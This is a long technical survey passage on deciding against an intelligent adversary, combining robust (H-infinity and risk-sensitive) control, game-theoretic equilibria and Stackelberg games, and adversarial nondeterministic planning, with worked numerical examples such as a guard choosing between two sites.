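# Combining robust control, planning and game theory for decisions against an intelligent adversary

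## The problem and the three methods

Decision making against an intelligent adversary means choosing actions over time while an opponent with conflicting goals does the same. Their goals may be directly opposed or conflict only in part, and the decision maker rarely knows for certain what the opponent wants or how it will respond. Military staffs, network defenders and poker players all face this problem. Robust control from engineering, AI planning from computer science, and game theory from mathematics and economics all apply to it. Researchers in each field began by simplifying away a different part of the problem.

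In *Adversarial Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, for example, an autonomous interceptor has to stop an autonomous drone on its way to a target on the ground, and neither side fully knows the other's cost function, the quantity the other tries to minimise. Wind can also push the drone off course, but unlike the wind, the drone may react to what the interceptor does. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) calls uncertainty about other agents endogenous because a decision maker who changes its own behaviour also changes what it is uncertain about.

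### Terms

The state is the set of facts about the situation at a moment that matter for what can happen next. For the interceptor these are the positions and speeds of both craft, and perhaps the charge left in the batteries. Write x(t) for the state at step t, u(t) for the decision maker's action and v(t) for the opponent's. Write w(t) for a disturbance, which is an input to the system that the decision maker does not choose, such as wind. The situation then develops as

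x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), v(t), w(t)),

and the decision maker wants to keep small a loss that adds up over the steps. The opponent's action v(t) also fits the definition of a disturbance, since the decision maker does not choose it either. Robust control exploits this, and much of the trouble with using it against an opponent starts here too.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation that may arise. Unlike a fixed list of actions, a policy can react to what happens. An opponent model is a prediction of how the opponent will act, with or without an account of its goals. Two examples are "it dives when chased" and "it wants to reach the airport by the shortest route".

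A best response is the policy that does best against a given policy of the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone, so that each policy is a best response to the others. In a zero-sum game one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, and the equilibrium is then a saddle point. If J(π, σ) is the decision maker's loss when it follows policy π and the opponent follows σ, the pair (π\*, σ\*) is a saddle point when

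J(π\*, σ) ≤ J(π\*, σ\*) ≤ J(π, σ\*) for every π and every σ.

The left-hand inequality guarantees that a decision maker who follows π\* loses no more than J(π\*, σ\*), whatever the opponent does. An equilibrium of a general-sum game, where one side's loss need not be the other's gain, gives no such guarantee, because an opponent who departs from its equilibrium policy may hurt both itself and the decision maker.

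### What each field supplies

An engineer who uses robust control starts from a model of a system, such as an aircraft, and an uncertainty set, which contains all the ways the model may be wrong or the world may push on the system. The engineer computes a policy that works for every member of the set. *dkpy* (2025), a paper on Python software for such designs, distinguishes robust performance, which means meeting the specification under every perturbation, from a weaker property, where a design stays stable under every perturbation but may perform well only when the nominal model is exact. *Robust and Gain-Scheduling H2 Control Techniques for LFT Uncertain and Parameter-Dependent Systems* (2026) describes the standard tools, H-infinity control and mu-synthesis, as methods that prioritize worst-case performance and guarantee stability and the damping of disturbances. These methods need no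 probabilities and no theory of why the disturbance behaves as it does, which is attractive when the disturbance is a person. However, the guarantee holds only within the set, and the engineer cannot simply enlarge the set, since *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) derives bounds beyond which no robust policy exists. Robust control also ignores the opponent's own interests. A worst-case design prepares for moves that no sane opponent would make, and Velasevic and colleagues regard the result as overly conservative because it gives up performance in ordinary conditions.

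Planning researchers worked on a different problem, finding long sequences of actions. Their programs take a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it causes, and search for a sequence that leads from start to goal. To relieve a guard post, for example, someone has to fetch the key before driving out, and also refuel the van if the tank is low. Planners can work out such sequences over a great many steps, and if the model is right, the plan reaches the goal. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a set of slides for a textbook on planning and acting, lists the assumptions of the classical version: a finite and static world, a single actor, no simultaneous actions, and no uncertainty about what an action will do. With only one actor, the model has no opponent, so if somebody slashes the van's tyres halfway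 through, the plan doesn't specify what to do next. Planning researchers have since relaxed most of these assumptions, but doing so requires more computation.

Game theory models the opponent explicitly. Shamma (2019), in *Game theory, learning, and control systems*, defines a game by its players, the actions open to each, and each player's utility function, which scores every combination of actions by how much that player likes it. Theorists use these to compute an equilibrium. The subject was familiar mainly to specialists, many of them in the military, when the research institute RAND first published its primer, *The Compleat Strategyst* (1954), and it is now the usual way to describe conflicts of interest. Game theory doesn't explain where the utility functions come from. *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that game-theoretic planners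 for robots and vehicles assume perfect knowledge of the other agents' cost functions and dynamics. Shamma also notes that computing an equilibrium can be intractable, that it is unclear how players who know little about each other would ever reach one, and that a game may have several.

That last worry is serious even in a very simple game. *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory* (Başar, 2026), a plenary lecture, revisits a counterexample Başar published in 1974. The state is a single number, the losses are quadratic, and one player acts twice and the other once, yet the game has uncountably many Nash equilibria. They arise because the player who acts twice remembers the starting state at its second move, and can combine it with the current state in infinitely many ways that all give the same action if nobody deviates. The combinations differ in how that player would react to a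 deviation, so each amounts to a different threat, and different threats support different opening moves. In one version, the player with two moves can push its own loss towards zero at the other's expense by picking a suitable equilibrium.

Başar's solution is to add a small random disturbance at every step and then shrink it to zero, which leaves a single equilibrium. This works in theory, but a real opponent may not have adopted the same method. Having several equilibria matters less in zero-sum games, because all saddle points have the same value and players can combine policies from different ones. In other games, a defender who knew the opponent's goals exactly could still be unsure what the opponent will do.

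### A guard and two sites

A single guard can protect site A or site B, and an opponent will attack one of them. The defender loses 10 if the opponent attacks A while it is unguarded, 4 if the opponent attacks B while it is unguarded, and nothing if the attacked site is guarded. Suppose the game is zero-sum, so the opponent gains whatever the defender loses.

| Defender's choice | Loss if the attack is on A | Loss if the attack is on B | Largest expected loss |
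|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Guard B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Guard A with probability 5/7, otherwise B | 20/7 | 20/7 | 20/7, about 2.9 |

A defender who relies on prediction guards the site where the opponent model predicts an attack. If the model predicts B, the defender loses 0 when the prediction is right and 10, the worst outcome in the game, when it is wrong. A defender who wants the best fixed choice under the worst case compares the largest possible loss from guarding each site, 4 for A and 10 for B, and guards A. The opponent's best response is to attack B, and the defender loses 4. An opponent will attack A only if they are careless or badly informed about where the guard is, and then the defender loses nothing.

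The equilibrium does better by using chance. If the defender guards A with probability p, the expected loss is 10(1 − p) from an attack on A and 4p from an attack on B. The opponent will choose whichever is larger, so the defender makes them equal: 10 − 10p = 4p, which gives p = 5/7 and an expected loss of 20/7 whatever the opponent does. By the same reasoning, the opponent attacks A with probability 2/7 and B with probability 5/7, which makes the defender's expected loss 20/7 wherever the guard stands. The opponent usually attacks B, the less valuable site, because the guard is usually at A. Guarding B because of a prediction would beat the mixture only if the true probability of an attack on B were above 5/7.

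The loss of 20/7 is an average. On any one night the loss is 0, 4 or 10, and if the adversary attacks A, there is a 2/7 chance that A is unguarded. A defender who could survive a loss of 4 but not one of 10 might reasonably prefer to keep the guard at A and accept a higher average loss. Robust control, in its usual form, bounds the worst possible loss, while the equilibrium mixture bounds only the average loss.

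Randomising also helps only if the opponent cannot see the draw before acting. The defender can announce the 5/7 probability of guarding A without losing anything, because both attacks cause the same expected loss. But if the attacker sees which post the guard takes and then strikes the other site, the mixture loses 4 with probability 5/7 and 10 with probability 2/7, an average of 40/7, or about 5.7. That is worse than always guarding A, which loses at most 4. The same problem arises if the guard draws once and stays at that post for a week, because the attacker can look before striking. So the value of a mixed policy depends on who observes what and when, which the table of losses does not include.

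The example has also assumed that the defender knows what the attacker wants. Suppose instead that the attacker gains 1 from an unguarded A and 4 from an unguarded B, perhaps because B holds something it can sell, while the defender's losses stay at 10 and 4. A defender who knows this can announce that it will guard A with a probability just above 1/5. The attacker then slightly prefers B, which is guarded almost four-fifths of the time, and the defender's expected loss falls to about 0.8. If the defender has misjudged the attacker's goals and the attack comes at A, the expected loss is about 8. Guarding A with probability 5/7 gives an expected loss of 20/7 in both cases, because that probability was chosen to minimize the worst-case loss, whatever the attacker prefers.

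This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other sees the commitment and chooses its best response. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, solve it for any number of sites, with tanks as the sites and drones as the attackers. They find the protection probabilities much as above, by making every target equally attractive to the attacker, and work through an example with eight targets. Their model assumes that both sides know all the payoffs. They grant that this assumption often fails in practice, and the gap between 0.8 and 8 gives some idea of how much worse the result can be when it does.

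### The case for joining the fields

The guard chooses once between two sites, with losses known in advance. Real opponents scout, feint and change plans over days, and the defender has to move vehicles and people in the right order to respond. Kott and Ownby (2015) argue in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* that no single field covers this problem. By adversarial reasoning they mean using computer methods to infer what an enemy believes and wants and to predict what it will do. They say this requires AI planning, robust control, cognitive modelling (the simulation of how people perceive and decide) and machine learning as well as game theory. They base part of their argument on experience with military software, including the battle planner CADET and the research programme RAID.

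They divide the work into three themes. The first is recognising intent and plans. If someone has photographed the fence at B and hired a van, a program can compare those steps with known ways of attacking and conclude that B is the likely target. The second is discovering deception, since that person may have wanted the cameras to record them taking the photographs. The last is forming a strategy, which for the guard means choosing a posting based on the other two.

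Game theory arguably has room for all of this already, since a large enough game with hidden information includes signals, false signals and the inferences each side draws from them. Hespanha's *Application and Value of Deception*, a chapter in the 2006 book described below, supports this view on one point. Deception can arise between strictly rational players, with no human emotions to exploit, and game theory gives answers on how to use it and how to guard against it. The practical reply on Kott and Ownby's side is that somebody has to write the game down before anyone can solve it, and for a real conflict the list of possible moves is enormous and the opponent's payoffs are guesses. Plan recognition and cognitive modelling supply those guesses, and planning methods cut the list down to moves worth considering. This seems a good case that a defender needs all the ingredients, but it does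 not explain how to combine them without losing what made each one valuable. A defender who chooses a posting directly from a recognised intent of "B" gives up the guarantee of 20/7 and is back to risking 10. Once the opponent learns that the defender reacts to vans and photographs, staging them becomes worthwhile.

The fullest early collection on the subject is *Adversarial Reasoning* (2006), which Kott edited with William McEneaney. It follows the same order, from intent through deception to strategy. The early chapters include a method of plan recognition for computer network security, and the chapters on deception re-examine D-Day and the Battle of Midway. The part on strategy ranges from poker and Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player sees the other's pieces, to control problems with partial and corrupted information. It ends with *Learning from and about the Opponent*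 (Huang and Sycara, 2006), which covers programs that learn while playing. The book mostly treats the disciplines separately, with one technique per chapter. A chapter on robustness against deception comes closer to combining them. It sets up a game in which one side sees only part of the state, and compares a risk-averse policy with one designed to withstand deception.

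## Robust control as a game against the worst disturbance

Robust control and game theory share one fully developed theory, H-infinity control. Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, trace the connection to the 1960s, when control engineers saw that designing a controller to withstand the worst disturbance is one player's problem in a game. Early attempts stalled because the theory of differential games, which are played in continuous time, was still at an early stage, particularly on what each player knows when it moves. H-infinity control began separately, with George Zames's work in 1981, and theorists later derived it again as a game. It is therefore a natural place to test the idea that an intelligent adversary is simply a worst-case disturbance.

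### The guarantee

Take a system whose state develops as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t),

where the matrix A describes how the state changes if nobody acts and B describes the effect of the decision maker's action. The loss J adds up the squared deviations of the state from zero and the squared actions over all steps, with weights that the engineer picks. Engineers call the sum of squares of a signal its energy, so J measures the energy of everything the engineer wants to keep small, and the sum of w(t)² is the energy of the disturbance.

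An H-infinity design with level γ guarantees that, if the system starts at zero,

J ≤ γ² × (energy of w), for every disturbance w.

With γ = 2, for example, gusts of wind with total energy 1 cannot cause a loss above 4, however they are timed. The classical alternative, the linear-quadratic regulator, treats the gusts as random noise with known statistics and minimises the average loss. Its average loss is lower if the statistics are right, but it gives no guarantee for any particular sequence of gusts.

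An engineer would like the smallest γ that any policy can achieve. Bernhard (2015), in *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games*, explains that the tractable question is whether a given γ is achievable. The guarantee requires J − γ² × (energy of w) to stay at or below zero for every w. The engineer can therefore treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which an opponent picks w to maximize this quantity and the decision maker tries to minimize it. If the decision maker can keep it from exceeding zero, the given γ is achievable, and the engineer tries a smaller one.

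The imaginary opponent can make the disturbance w as large as it likes, but its score falls by γ² for each unit of energy in w. A low γ penalizes large disturbances less, so a policy that copes with this opponent carries a stronger guarantee. If the system starts away from zero, the loss is at most the value of the game from that starting state plus γ² times the energy of w.

### The Isaacs equation

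The mathematics for such games came from a military problem. Rufus Isaacs studied pursuit and evasion at RAND in the early 1950s, and his work was largely ignored until his book appeared in 1965, according to Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*. Isaacs's central tool was a function V(t, x), the value of the game to be played from state x at time t onwards. In discrete time it satisfies

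V(t, x) = min over u, max over w, of [ loss at this step − γ²w² + V(t+1, next state) ].

The engineer computes V backwards one step at a time, starting from the final step, where V is the cost of ending in a given state. The policy is the minimising u at each state. For systems with finitely many states, this recursion is the robust Bellman equation.

In continuous time the recursion becomes the Isaacs equation,

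∂V/∂t + min over u, max over w, of H(t, x, ∇V, u, w) = 0,

where H is the rate at which the payoff accumulates plus the rate at which the motion of the state changes V. The saddle point depends on the Isaacs condition, that for every t, x and gradient the minimum over u of the maximum over w of H equals the maximum over w of the minimum over u. If the two are equal, it makes no difference which side commits first at any instant. If they differ, the side that moves second has an advantage, and the answer depends on an order of moves that the engineer may have assumed without much thought.

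In the usual H-infinity problem, with quadratic costs and an additive disturbance, the best control pushes the state down the slope of V, and the worst disturbance pushes it up the slope with a strength proportional to 1/γ². *State-dependent Riccati equation feedback stabilization for nonlinear PDEs* (2021) gives both formulas and notes that letting γ go to infinity removes the disturbance and recovers ordinary optimal control.

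The equation is hard to solve because V depends on the whole state, and the work of tabulating it multiplies with every extra dimension. Bernhard's entry on pursuit games puts the practical limit at three or four dimensions, counting time as one if the game changes over time. The interceptor and the drone of the previous section each have three position coordinates and three velocity coordinates, which makes twelve dimensions, or six if only their relative motion matters.

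This limit does not apply to linear systems with quadratic losses. There V(t, x) is a quadratic form x′M(t)x, so a single matrix per step describes it completely, and a Riccati equation gives each matrix from the one after it. *hinf optimal control dynamic games* (2018), a blog post that follows Başar and Bernhard's derivation, states the condition for a unique saddle point: γ²I − M must be positive definite at every later step. This means that the penalty on a disturbance must exceed, in every direction, the extra loss the disturbance can cause. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) applies the game to quadrotors, which are drones with four rotors, and uses a learning algorithm to search for the pair of policies. For such systems the saddle point may not solve the H-infinity problem exactly, because the two solutions are known to coincide only under special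 conditions such as linearity.

### One step by hand

Let the state be a single number, x = 1. The decision maker chooses u, the imaginary opponent chooses w, and the state becomes 1 + u + w. The decision maker wants to end near zero without a large action, so the two sides play over

u² + (1 + u + w)² − γ²w².

The opponent's best reply to a given u is w = (1 + u)/(γ² − 1), which maximises the payoff only if γ² > 1. Substituting it into the payoff gives u² + c(1 + u)², where c = γ²/(γ² − 1). The decision maker minimises this with u = −c/(1 + c), and the value of the game is c/(1 + c).

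| γ² | c | Best u | Worst w | Value | Loss if w = 0 | Loss if w = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no disturbance | 1 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 2 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.56 | 1.44 |
| 1.25 | 5 | −5/6 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.72 | 1.39 |

The last two columns give the loss u² + (1 + u + w)², leaving out the opponent's penalty for the disturbance. As that penalty shrinks, the decision maker corrects more strongly. With no disturbance, the action −5/6 gives a loss about 44% higher than −1/2 does, and it gives a lower loss only if w exceeds 1/3.

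The pairs in the table are saddle points. If the decision maker knew w, the best action would be −(1 + w)/2, which is −2/3 for w = 1/3 and −5/6 for w = 2/3, so each side is playing its best response to the other. For γ² = 2, the real loss is guaranteed to be at most 2/3 + 2w² for every w.

If the decision maker moves first and γ² is below 1, a large enough push adds more to the payoff than its penalty subtracts, so the opponent pushes without limit and no action keeps the payoff bounded. At γ² = 1, only u = −1 keeps it bounded, with a maximum of 1. The result can change if the decision maker sees w before choosing u. With γ² = 0.75, the opponent's best push is then w = 2, the reply is u = −3/2, and the value is 1.5. The game therefore has no saddle point at γ² = 0.75, and the level of protection an engineer can promise depends on what the decision maker sees before acting.

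Adding a second step shows how much a policy improves on a fixed list of actions. Suppose the decision maker acts twice and is penalized for each action and for the square of the final state, with γ² = 2. Working backwards, the value of the last step is 2/3 of the square of the state before it, and this replaces the final penalty when the decision maker chooses the first action. The best first action is −1/2, the best second action is −2/3 of the state reached by then, and the value is 1/2.

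Suppose the decision maker must fix both actions in advance. An opponent who wants to shift the final state by W can split the push into two equal parts and incur a penalty of only γ²W²/2. If γ² is below 2, the opponent always gains by pushing, and no fixed pair of actions keeps the payoff bounded. A decision maker who sees the state in between can cancel part of the first push before the second arrives, and can keep the payoff bounded for any γ² above 1. Bernhard proves more generally that a saddle point in fixed action sequences exists only if a second, more demanding Riccati equation has a solution, while a solution to the ordinary one is enough for policies that react to the state. Planning a long operation and then carrying it out without observing the state loses this advantage.

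Bernhard also sets out the H-infinity solution for a decision maker who sees the state only through imperfect sensors. The decision maker applies the same rule as before, but to a "worst case state" instead of a measured one. This estimate comes from working out which state and disturbance would do the most harm given the readings so far, not from statistics. One Riccati equation governs the control and another governs the estimate. A condition that couples them must also hold, so a system can be easy to control and easy to observe and still fail at the chosen γ. Estimates that lean towards costly states also appear in work on deception.

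### Random noise with a price on tampering

H-infinity control uses no probabilities, yet the same action comes out of a problem with random noise if the decision maker dislikes bad luck strongly enough. Write C for the total loss, which now depends on chance. Risk-sensitive control minimises

(1/θ) × ln E[exp(θC)].

The exponential gives large losses extra weight. *Robust Decentralized Control of Coupled Systems via Risk Sensitive Control* (2024) explains that the criterion tends to the ordinary average loss as θ goes to zero and to the worst possible loss as θ goes to infinity. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) explains that a finite positive θ penalises the variance of the loss as well as its average, while a negative θ describes a decision maker who seeks risk.

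In the example of the guard with two sites, a defender using the equilibrium mixture guards A with probability 5/7 and risks a loss of 10 if the attack comes there. With θ = 1/2, the criterion is about 7.5 for an attack on A and 3.4 for an attack on B. A defender who uses the criterion should therefore guard A more often, with a probability of about 0.96, which gives both attacks a score of 3.9. As θ shrinks, the best probability returns to 5/7, and as θ grows, it approaches 1. The criterion thus gives a range of choices between the equilibrium mixture and always guarding A, as a defender would if a loss of 10 were fatal.

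A formula from probability theory turns this into a game. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) states it for finitely many outcomes. In terms of θ it reads

(1/θ) × ln E_p[exp(θC)] = max over q of { E_q[C] − (1/θ) × D(q‖p) }.

Here p is the decision maker's probability distribution over outcomes, q is any alternative to it, and D(q‖p), the relative entropy, is the sum of q ln(q/p) over the outcomes. It is zero when q equals p and grows as q puts more probability on outcomes that are unlikely under p. A risk-sensitive decision maker therefore makes the same choices as one who cares about averages but faces an imaginary opponent, who may replace p with q but incurs a penalty of 1/θ per unit of relative entropy. In the guard's case, with an attack on A and θ = 1/2, the opponent's best choice of q raises the chance that A is unguarded from 2/7 (about 29 per cent) to 98 per cent.

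Risk-sensitive control matches H-infinity control exactly in the one-step example. Suppose the disturbance is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Shifting its mean by w has a relative entropy of w²/2, so with a penalty of 1/θ per unit of relative entropy, the penalty for the shift is w²/(2θ). With θ = 1/(2γ²) this is γ²w², the same penalty as before. The imaginary opponent would also widen the noise, but this adds the same amount to the criterion for every u. The risk-sensitive decision maker therefore minimises u² + c(1 + u)² plus a constant and chooses −c/(1 + c), as in the table. When γ² falls to 1, the expected exponential becomes infinite.

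Because the maximum over q is at least as large as the value for any particular q, the formula also gives a guarantee:

E_q[C] ≤ (1/θ) × ln E_p[exp(θC)] + (1/θ) × D(q‖p), for every q.

The average loss under the true distribution q exceeds the risk-sensitive value by at most a multiple of the distance between the model and q. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems* derives the same bound for quantum systems, so the bound is not specific to linear systems.

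Dupuis, in *Robust control of a risk-sensitive performance measure*, traces the robust side of risk-sensitive control to David Jacobson's 1973 work. Peter Whittle gave an approximate small-noise solution for nonlinear systems whose state is only partly observed, which James and Baras (1994) call not rigorous but "very insightful". Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000), in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, explicitly defined the uncertainty set as every noise distribution within a given relative entropy of the nominal one. Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control*, proved a stochastic version of the small gain theorem, which bounds the average power of a system's output by the power of its input. More recently, *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) converts a class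 of stochastic problems into deterministic games, provided the disturbances enter the dynamics and the costs linearly.

Economists adopted the theory for a different purpose, to find policies that still work when their model is wrong. A central bank, for example, may trust its model only roughly and worry that a policy that works in the model will fail in the economy. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, describe a decision maker who plays against a "malevolent agent" who distorts the model's probabilities, subject to an entropy penalty. The agent is a device for finding good policies and does not represent a real opponent. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, relate several versions of this game to one another and to an older theory of decisions under ambiguity, in which people judge an option by the worst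 of several probability distributions. Kasa limits the "evil agent" to keep decision makers from being too pessimistic. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, propose choosing the agent's strength by computing how often a statistician with the available data would confuse the distorted model with the original. If the data would expose the distortion almost immediately, the agent is too strong to be plausible.

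### Is an intelligent adversary a worst-case disturbance?

Replacing the disturbance w with a real opponent's action v turns H-infinity control into a way of choosing actions against that opponent. This looks like a return to the origins of differential game theory, since Isaacs had real pursuers and evaders in mind. The substitution assumes that the opponent wants the exact opposite of what the decision maker wants, knows the state and the decision maker's policy, and has resources bounded as in the model. It also assumes that the limits on the opponent's behaviour stay the same whatever the decision maker does.

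The assumption of exact opposition fails whenever the opponent has interests of its own. As with the attacker who prefers site B, a defender who knows those interests can do much better than one who assumes the worst. Velasevic and colleagues object to treating other agents as disturbances for this reason, since decision makers with objectives should stay fairly close to what those objectives recommend. H-infinity control also assumes that the opponent weighs our loss against its own effort in a fixed ratio. In the one-step game, a unit of our loss is worth exactly 1/γ² units of effort to the opponent, and a real opponent has no reason to use that ratio.

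The loss function can also understate the harm an opponent does. Suppose it measures the interceptor's distance from its station, and the opponent wants the interceptor to empty its battery before the real attack. Small feints might add little to this loss but cause serious harm later. The guarantee covers only what the loss function measures, and an opponent with other goals has no reason to try to increase that quantity.

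Bernhard defines the standard differential game as one in which both players know the state exactly and instantly, though usually not each other's current action. A real opponent may have poor cameras. Against such an opponent, the worst-case design is safe but wasteful, because it ignores the benefit of concealment. Within the linear-quadratic game, ignoring concealment loses nothing, since the saddle point involves no randomising and the decision maker can publish the policy. In the guard's problem, however, the mixture is better than a fixed posting because the draw is concealed.

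Woodbury (2019), in *Estimation-Based Solutions to Incomplete Information Pursuit-Evasion Games*, drops the assumption that each side knows the other's strategy and the weights in its cost function. In simulated pursuits between spacecraft and between a missile and its target, the players estimate those weights from each other's movements. This recovers some of the performance lost by planning for the worst case, but an opponent can exploit it by moving in ways that make these estimates wrong. Woodbury also designs such deceptive strategies.

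A wrong assumption about the opponent's resources can increase the decision maker's loss, and in the one-step game the increase is much larger when the decision maker underrates the opponent. If the opponent's true penalty is 5 for each unit of w², a decision maker who knows this plays −5/9 and loses 0.62, while one who overrates the opponent by assuming a penalty of 1.25 plays −5/6 and loses 0.74. If the true penalty is 1.25 and the decision maker underrates the opponent by assuming 5, the opponent plays w = 16/9 and the loss is 5.2, compared with 1.4 under the correct assumption.

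The guarantee still holds in the bad case, but it only promises a loss below 0.56 + 5w², which is large when w is 16/9. If the model instead sets a hard limit on the opponent's energy and the opponent exceeds it, the promised maximum no longer applies. The engineer also cannot keep raising the limit to be safe.

Relative entropy has a limit that matters more against people than against noise. D(q‖p) is finite only if q gives no weight to outcomes that have zero probability under p. So the imaginary opponent can make unlikely events likely, but it can't use a tunnel into the building if the defender's model has no tunnel. Hansen and Sargent's method for setting the opponent's strength is also less reliable against people, because it uses past data to rule out large distortions, and a hostile planner can behave normally while the defender collects data.

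A budget also has to carry over from step to step. Chen, Epstein and Schneider, who criticized the economists' theory, found that its preferences can become inconsistent over time if the malevolent agent can choose its distortion again halfway through. Hansen and Sargent explain that this happens because the agent could assign zero probability to what has already happened, which would use none of its budget and leave it an unlimited budget for the future. They fix this by treating the remaining budget as part of the state. For a real opponent, the equivalent is to include the number of drones it has left in x(t), which is hard because somebody has to estimate that number.

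Robust control is least suited to an opponent whose limits change in response to the decision maker's action. In the game, w responds to u, but the set of possible w, or the penalty on w, does not. Suppose that in the one-step problem the opponent can push by at most 1/3 as long as the decision maker's action is at most 1/2 in magnitude, and that any stronger action makes it bring up reserves, which raise the limit to 2/3. An engineer measures the opponent during a quiet period, finds the limit of 1/3, computes the best action as −2/3 and expects a loss of at most 0.89. The action provokes the opponent, and the loss is 1.44. The engineer measures again, finds a limit of 2/3, switches to −5/6 and reduces the loss to 1.39. The milder action −1/2 would have kept the loss to 0.94, but the engineer could not discover this by measuring the opponent under the stronger policies.

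### The reply, and its price

Worst-case design has a good defence against much of this criticism. For γ² = 2, the loss is at most 2/3 + 2w² for every w, and the derivation assumes nothing about what the opponent wants, knows or believes. *hinf optimal control dynamic games* derives the general bound from the saddle-point inequality alone. The bound therefore also holds against a confused opponent or one with unusual goals. The same defence applies to opponents who react. If the engineer had allowed for pushes of up to 2/3 from the start, the action −5/6 would have guaranteed a loss of at most 1.39, with or without provocation.

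This reply settles the premises about goals and knowledge, as long as the loss function includes everything that matters. If those premises are false, the decision maker has been too cautious but is still protected. The reply does not settle the other two premises, because the guarantee may not hold against an opponent that has more resources than the set allows or whose resources grow in response to the policy. The only remedy within robust control is a larger set. In the example, enlarging the set to cover provocation gave a guaranteed loss of 1.39, while an engineer who understood the opponent's reaction could have guaranteed 0.94.

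Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros (2022), in *On the Regret of H∞ Control*, measure the loss from preparing for the worst disturbance more generally. They use regret, the extra loss compared with a decision maker who knew the whole disturbance in advance. They prove that the regret of an H-infinity controller is at most k₁d + k₂d², where d is the size of the difference between the worst disturbance and the one that actually occurs. An optimistic controller, which treats a forecast of the disturbance as certain, has regret of at most a constant times the square of the forecast error. For errors of equal size, the H-infinity controller has the higher upper bound. In a simulation with a one-dimensional state over 100 steps, they drew random disturbances at each distance from the assumed one and recorded the highest regret, which grew at about the same rate as the bounds.

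In the one-step problem, worst-case design is exactly equivalent to always forecasting the worst push. A decision maker who prepares for a push of ŵ and meets a push of w has a regret of (w − ŵ)²/2, whether ŵ came from a forecast or a worst-case calculation. Preparing for 2/3 and meeting no push gives a regret of 0.22, and so does preparing for no push and meeting 2/3. The extra terms that Karapetyan and colleagues find over many steps arise because the H-infinity controller also reacts to the state more strongly than it should in calm conditions.

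Although the two mistakes have equal regret, the cautious one ends in a loss of 0.72 and the optimistic one in a loss of 1.61. The comparison also treats forecast errors as if they came from nature. An opponent who learns the forecast can choose the push that makes it most wrong, but cannot exploit the worst-case design this way. If the opponent seldom attacks at full strength, however, the cautious decision maker loses a little more than necessary almost every time. One way to reduce this extra loss is to penalise the imaginary opponent for departing from the real one's predicted behaviour. Velasevic and colleagues obtain both the Nash equilibrium and H-infinity control as limits of such a penalty.

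## Planning many moves ahead and carrying out the plan

The policies in the previous section repeatedly correct a few numbers, such as a position or a speed. Most operations against an opponent also require different actions in the right order, like the van trip to relieve the guard post. The opponent will interfere at a point where a fixed list of actions doesn't include a response.

### From a list of actions to a policy

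A plan that has to survive interference needs an action for every situation the opponent can bring about. Planning researchers call this a policy or a contingent plan, for example "drive out, and if there is a roadblock, turn back and take the ferry". Such plans grow quickly. If the opponent has three possible replies to each of ten actions, the operation can go in 59,049 ways. Choosing each action by the current state instead of the full history helps, because many histories lead to the same state, but there may be too many states as well. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (Geffner and Geffner, 2018) describes a car on a road with a spare tyre at every stop. The car may or may not use each spare it passes, so the number of possible situations doubles with every stop. The program in the paper can ignore the spares behind the car, which no longer matter,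 and find a policy that grows only in proportion to the length of the road.

Planners also differ in what they count as success. Pistore and Roveri (2003), in *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking*, call a plan weak if it has a chance of reaching the goal and strong if it is guaranteed to reach it. A strong cyclic plan may repeat steps, but it always has a chance of finishing, and it reaches the goal if it finishes. For example, a driver might turn the ignition key until the van starts. This works if the starter motor is fair, meaning that every possible outcome eventually occurs if the driver keeps trying. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) explains that strong planning treats every uncertain outcome as adversarial, while strong cyclic planning treats every one as fair. Most planners have one of these assumptions built in, so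 a user can't combine them.

An opponent is not fair in this sense. Waiting at a gate until it opens is a good plan if the gate opens at random, but an opponent who has the key can keep it locked. *OBDD-Based Optimistic and Strong Cyclic Adversarial Planning* (Jensen, Veloso and Bowling, 2001) gives an example in which an opponent defeats a strong cyclic plan. The decision maker can reach the goal through state F or state U. In either state, the two sides simultaneously choose plus or minus, and the decision maker reaches the goal if the signs differ. If the signs match in F, both sides choose again. In U, they choose again after two pluses, but two minuses lead to a dead end.

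An ordinary strong cyclic planner accepts the route through U, because choosing plus never leads to the dead end and may lead to the goal. An opponent who works this out will choose plus every time, and the decision maker will never get out of U. Jensen and colleagues' algorithm therefore rejects U and goes through F, where the decision maker can choose at random. If it chooses with equal probabilities, each try succeeds half the time whatever the opponent does, and the chance of ten failures in a row is below one in a thousand. As with the guard and the two sites, randomising works only if the opponent can't see the choice before making its own.

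The algorithm is stricter than some decision makers need. A decision maker in U who chooses minus with probability 1% reaches the goal with probability at least 99%. If the opponent keeps choosing plus, the decision maker eventually chooses minus and reaches the goal. If the opponent chooses minus, the signs match with probability only 1%. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) criticises strong cyclic planning for a related kind of pessimism. If a strong plan exists, the strong cyclic planning algorithm returns it, even when it takes many steps and a plan that might need repeating would probably finish in one.

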